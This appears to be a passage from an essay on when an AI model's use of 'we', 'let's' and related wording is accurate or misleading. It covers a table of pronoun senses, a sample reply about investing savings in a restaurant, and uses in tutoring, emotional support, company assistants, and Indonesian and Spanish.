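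Banning "we" may achieve little, since "I" had only a small effect in Cohn and colleagues' experiment. It can also create problems. Replacing "we" with "you" may make the assistant seem to be handing the work back, and using no pronoun may leave it unclear who acted. A user who reads "Transferred the savings" might wonder whether the assistant made the transfer or the bank did so automatically. "I transferred the savings, as you asked" is clearer, and it needn't suggest a human mind. Freire and colleagues use "agentic tool" for a system that can act with some independence while people set its goals, without implying that it has humanlike intentions.

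Miller's ban on preferences could be more harmful than the ban on "we". It would turn "I'd advise against putting in all your savings" into something like "Full investment: no emergency reserve". The second version warns of the same risk but is easier to mistake for a detail of the plan. A user who overlooks a warning about code may soon discover the problem when a test fails, but a restaurant can take years to fail.

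### Allowing "we" as ordinary politeness

Developers could allow assistants to say "let's", since people say it all the time without forming a partnership. If Jansen is right, users may hear it as mere convention. No experiment has shown that an assistant's "let's" misleads people. A rule against it could make replies stilted and would do little about their warmth in general.

In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) defend humanlike wording more generally. They argue that researchers have concentrated on its risks and neglected its benefits, such as making a system easier to use. In their view, designers should adjust how humanlike a system is to suit its purpose and its users' culture. They also cite research in which reassurance and personal pronouns increased trust.

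More trust is a benefit only if the assistant deserves it. Xiao and colleagues accept this and recommend matching a system's human likeness to its competence. However, an assistant may be much better at writing the restaurant email than at judging the restaurant, and the same "we" can affect how the user sees both, so a single setting for human likeness can't match both levels of competence in one reply. Xiao and colleagues also want designers to signal clearly that the system isn't human and to keep checking how its wording affects trust, so their argument doesn't support leaving "we" entirely unregulated.

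The argument that these words are ordinary politeness is strongest for "let's". It doesn't apply to "our decision to invest", which isn't a routine courtesy, and it is weak for "we" that means "you", which older adults found patronizing when nursing staff used it. If Wheeler is right that readers don't notice which pronoun an advertisement uses, users can't be relied on to complain when a pronoun misleads them.

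### Deciding by sense

Developers could instead allow "we" only where it is accurate. The table applies this policy to the six senses. "Analogy" marks recommendations supported by research on people, or on software in which more than the pronoun varied. "Argument" marks those supported by reasoning alone. None of the recommendations has direct evidence, meaning an experiment that varied this use of "we" in an assistant's replies and measured the effect on users.

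| Sense | When it is accurate | What it may wrongly imply | Plainer wording | Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint work: "Let's draft it" | User and assistant each do part of the task | The assistant has no doubts about the plan | "Here's a draft for you to edit" | Allow, but state any serious doubt | Analogy |
| Shared decision: "Our decision to invest" | Almost never | The assistant approves and shares responsibility | "Your decision to invest" | Avoid | Argument |
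| Record of the conversation: "As we agreed, the rent is high" | Both of them said so earlier | The user accepted something that only the assistant said | "You said earlier that the rent is high" | Allow if true | Argument |
| Human "we": "We all get nervous about money" | Never, outside role play | The assistant has human feelings | "Most people get nervous about money" | Avoid | Argument |
| Company "we": "We looked into your claim" | The company's staff did so | A person reviewed the case | "An automated check of your claim found no errors" | Allow if true | Argument |
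| "We" that means "you": "How are we feeling about this?" | Never, if taken literally | The user needs looking after | "How do you feel about this?" | Avoid | Analogy |

Polite hints helped some students and made no difference to others, and bank customers' reactions to "we" depended on how close they felt to the company. By analogy, these results suggest that "let's" is sometimes useful and often harmless in joint work, but they don't show whether users take it as approval. The evidence against "we" that means "you" is stronger and more consistent, but it comes from people speaking in hospitals.

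A model or a writer could check most of these cases by replacing "we" with "you and I". "You and I are drafting an email" is true, but "you and I are investing your savings" and "you and I get nervous about money" are false. If the result is absurd, as in "you and I don't sell your data", the "we" is exclusive, and the writer should check that the company has the policy. The test is less helpful when the assistant can act, because "you and I moved the money" could be partly true. "I moved the money, as you asked" is clearer about who did what.

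The test also misses what a sentence only suggests. "You and I can draft it" is accurate even if the user takes it as approval of the investment. A guideline would therefore need a second rule that the assistant should state any serious doubt about what the user is about to do, whichever pronoun it uses. This rule would cover "smart choice" and "here's a draft" as well as "let's draft it".

Unlike a ban, this policy requires judgment. Huang and colleagues' annotators found deference harder to judge than human "we", and a claim to share a decision is probably between the two in difficulty. Models will also make mistakes in applying the rule, and some users won't notice the difference between "our draft" and "our decision". Still, developers can remove the clearest cases without perfect agreement, and the plainer wordings in the table have little downside.

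### A better reply about the restaurant

An assistant could answer the request for an email saying yes to the brother like this:

> I'd advise against putting in all your savings, because you'd have nothing to fall back on if the restaurant closed. I haven't seen its accounts, so I can't say how likely that is. It's your decision, and here's the email if you want to go ahead:
>
> "I've thought about it, and yes, I'd like to put my savings into the restaurant. Can we talk this weekend about how to do it?"

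The first sentence gives the assistant's view plainly. "We might want to keep some savings back" would be more polite, but politeness theory suggests the user could miss the objection. The second sentence makes clear what the assistant hasn't assessed. Without it, the user might think the advice came from an analysis of the restaurant, or that the savings were the only thing wrong with the plan.

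The email contains no warning and no new conditions. Adding "once I've seen the accounts" might be sensible, and the assistant could suggest it, but adding it without asking would make the user's answer to their brother more cautious than they intended. The email does contain a "we", which accurately refers to the user and the brother. A filter that deleted every "we" from the assistant's output would damage that sentence, which the assistant wrote for the user to say.

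It is debatable whether the advice should come before the email. Users who see the email first may copy it and stop reading, but those who have already made up their minds may resent having to read an objection first. No experiment described here has tested the order. However, Liao and Sundar found that a small warning icon did not make people more skeptical of false health information, which suggests that warnings are easy to overlook.

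The assistant shouldn't add an opinion to every email. Users don't need one on whether to accept a dinner invitation, and if they see warnings all the time, they will probably learn to skip them. A reasonable threshold is to object only when a decision could do serious harm and is hard to reverse. If the user answers that they have other money set aside, the assistant should help without repeating the objection.

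Once the assistant has stated its view, the pronoun may hardly matter. If "here's the email" became "let's write the email", the user would still know that the assistant had advised against investing everything. Researchers could test this by showing users four versions of the reply, with and without the advice and with and without "let's", and asking whether the assistant approved of the investment. If "let's" made users more likely to say yes only when the advice was missing, developers could allow the word and work on getting models to state their doubts.

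This reply assumes that an assistant can give an opinion. Miller's instructions tell the model that it has no preferences, so a tool that followed them would only list the risks. This avoids presenting software output as a person's judgment. But people often ask an assistant what they should do, and a list of risks can leave them guessing at an answer the model could have given plainly. "I'd advise against it" also gives the user something definite to reject.

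### Tutoring

Style guidelines could allow a tutor to say "let's try it again", which can make a correction easier to take. The evidence on polite hints gives some support for allowing it. The guidelines could also advise against "we solved it" when the software supplied the key step, because students may then think that they could solve the next problem alone. A tutor that says "I gave you the first step, and you did the rest" tells them what they still have to learn. The advice about credit is based only on argument, but researchers could test it by asking students to predict their scores on a test without help.

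A tutor could also use "let's" less as a student gets used to the tutor. The evidence that students tire of polite feedback is weak, so developers would do better to let students choose a more direct style than to switch them to one automatically.

### Emotional support

"We'll get through this week" may comfort someone who is trying to stop drinking, especially if they feel close to the assistant. It also suggests that the assistant will be there all week, though it may respond only when the user opens the app. An alternative is "You got through last week. Who could you call if tonight is hard?" This gives the user credit and directs them to other people, as the Social AI Design Code recommends.

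A colder style has risks too. Someone who has just described a relapse could take a sudden switch to impersonal language as disapproval. The advice to avoid "we'll get through this" rests on argument, so developers should test it with users before applying it widely. The case for caution is stronger with children. OpenAI added guidance on appropriate relationships with teenagers to its Spec in August 2026, and the Social AI Design Code lets only adults override its defaults.

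The code's override is hard to apply to lonely adults. An adult can ask for a companion that says "we" as a friend would, and may fully understand that it is software. But the people who most want such a companion may also be the most likely to become dependent on it. Breaking character when signs of dependence appear protects them, but the assistant then changes its manner just when they are most attached to it.

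### Company assistants

Firms have a reason to like "we", since it can make them seem friendly without changing anything they do. An assistant can use "we" for the company's policies, but when only software did the work, the assistant should say so and tell the customer how to reach a person.

Inclusive "we" is riskier when the company and the customer want different things. "Let's find the right plan for you" suggests that the assistant is working for the customer, even if the company has set it up to sell the most expensive plan. The results for the insurer Aetna suggest that customers may distrust such wording, but some will believe it. "These are the plans we sell, and this one costs the least" gives the customer more useful information. A company that wants to write "let's" should first make sure that its assistant is working towards the customer's goal.

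A model's developer isn't the only one who decides how the model uses "we." Newsroom America reports that under OpenAI's Spec, other companies direct their own applications within boundaries that OpenAI sets. A company could instruct the model to ignore a rule against misleading uses of "we" if the rule is only a default style, but the model has a better reason to refuse if its developer treats those uses as dishonest.

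### Languages with more than one "we"

Indonesian has two words for "we". *Kita* includes the person addressed and *kami* excludes them. An insurer's assistant that reports a company policy should use *kami*, so it's clear that "we" means the company and doesn't include the customer.

This grammatical distinction doesn't remove the main problem. "Let's draft it", "our decision" and "we all get nervous about money" all include the user, so all three would take *kita*. Indonesian speakers still have to work out whether the assistant is sharing a task, claiming a share in a decision or counting itself among human beings. A model could also make a new kind of error by translating "we looked into your claim" with *kita*, which would mean that the customer had helped.

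English guidelines that list forbidden words will also miss cases in other languages. In Spanish, "let's check the figures" can be *revisemos las cifras*, where the verb ending expresses the "we". A filter for *nosotros*, the Spanish word for "we", would miss it. A guideline based on meaning is easier to translate, because it depends on whom the sentence covers and what they are said to share.

Users' reactions may also differ between cultures. Freire and colleagues describe research on robots in which East Asian participants who believed that objects can have a spirit were more inclined to attribute thought to a robot, while Western participants with that belief were more inclined to attribute emotion. That research didn't test pronouns, and Huang and colleagues' benchmark covers only conversations in English, so developers would need to test *kita* with Indonesian speakers.

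Researchers could also run studies in languages like Indonesian, which has separate words for a "we" that includes the listener (*kita*) and a "we" that doesn't (*kami*). Two versions of the Wells Fargo advertisement, differing only in that word, would remove the ambiguity of the English "we". Researchers could test an assistant's "we chose this plan" in the same way, to see whether users respond to being included in the decision or merely to a friendly-sounding plural.
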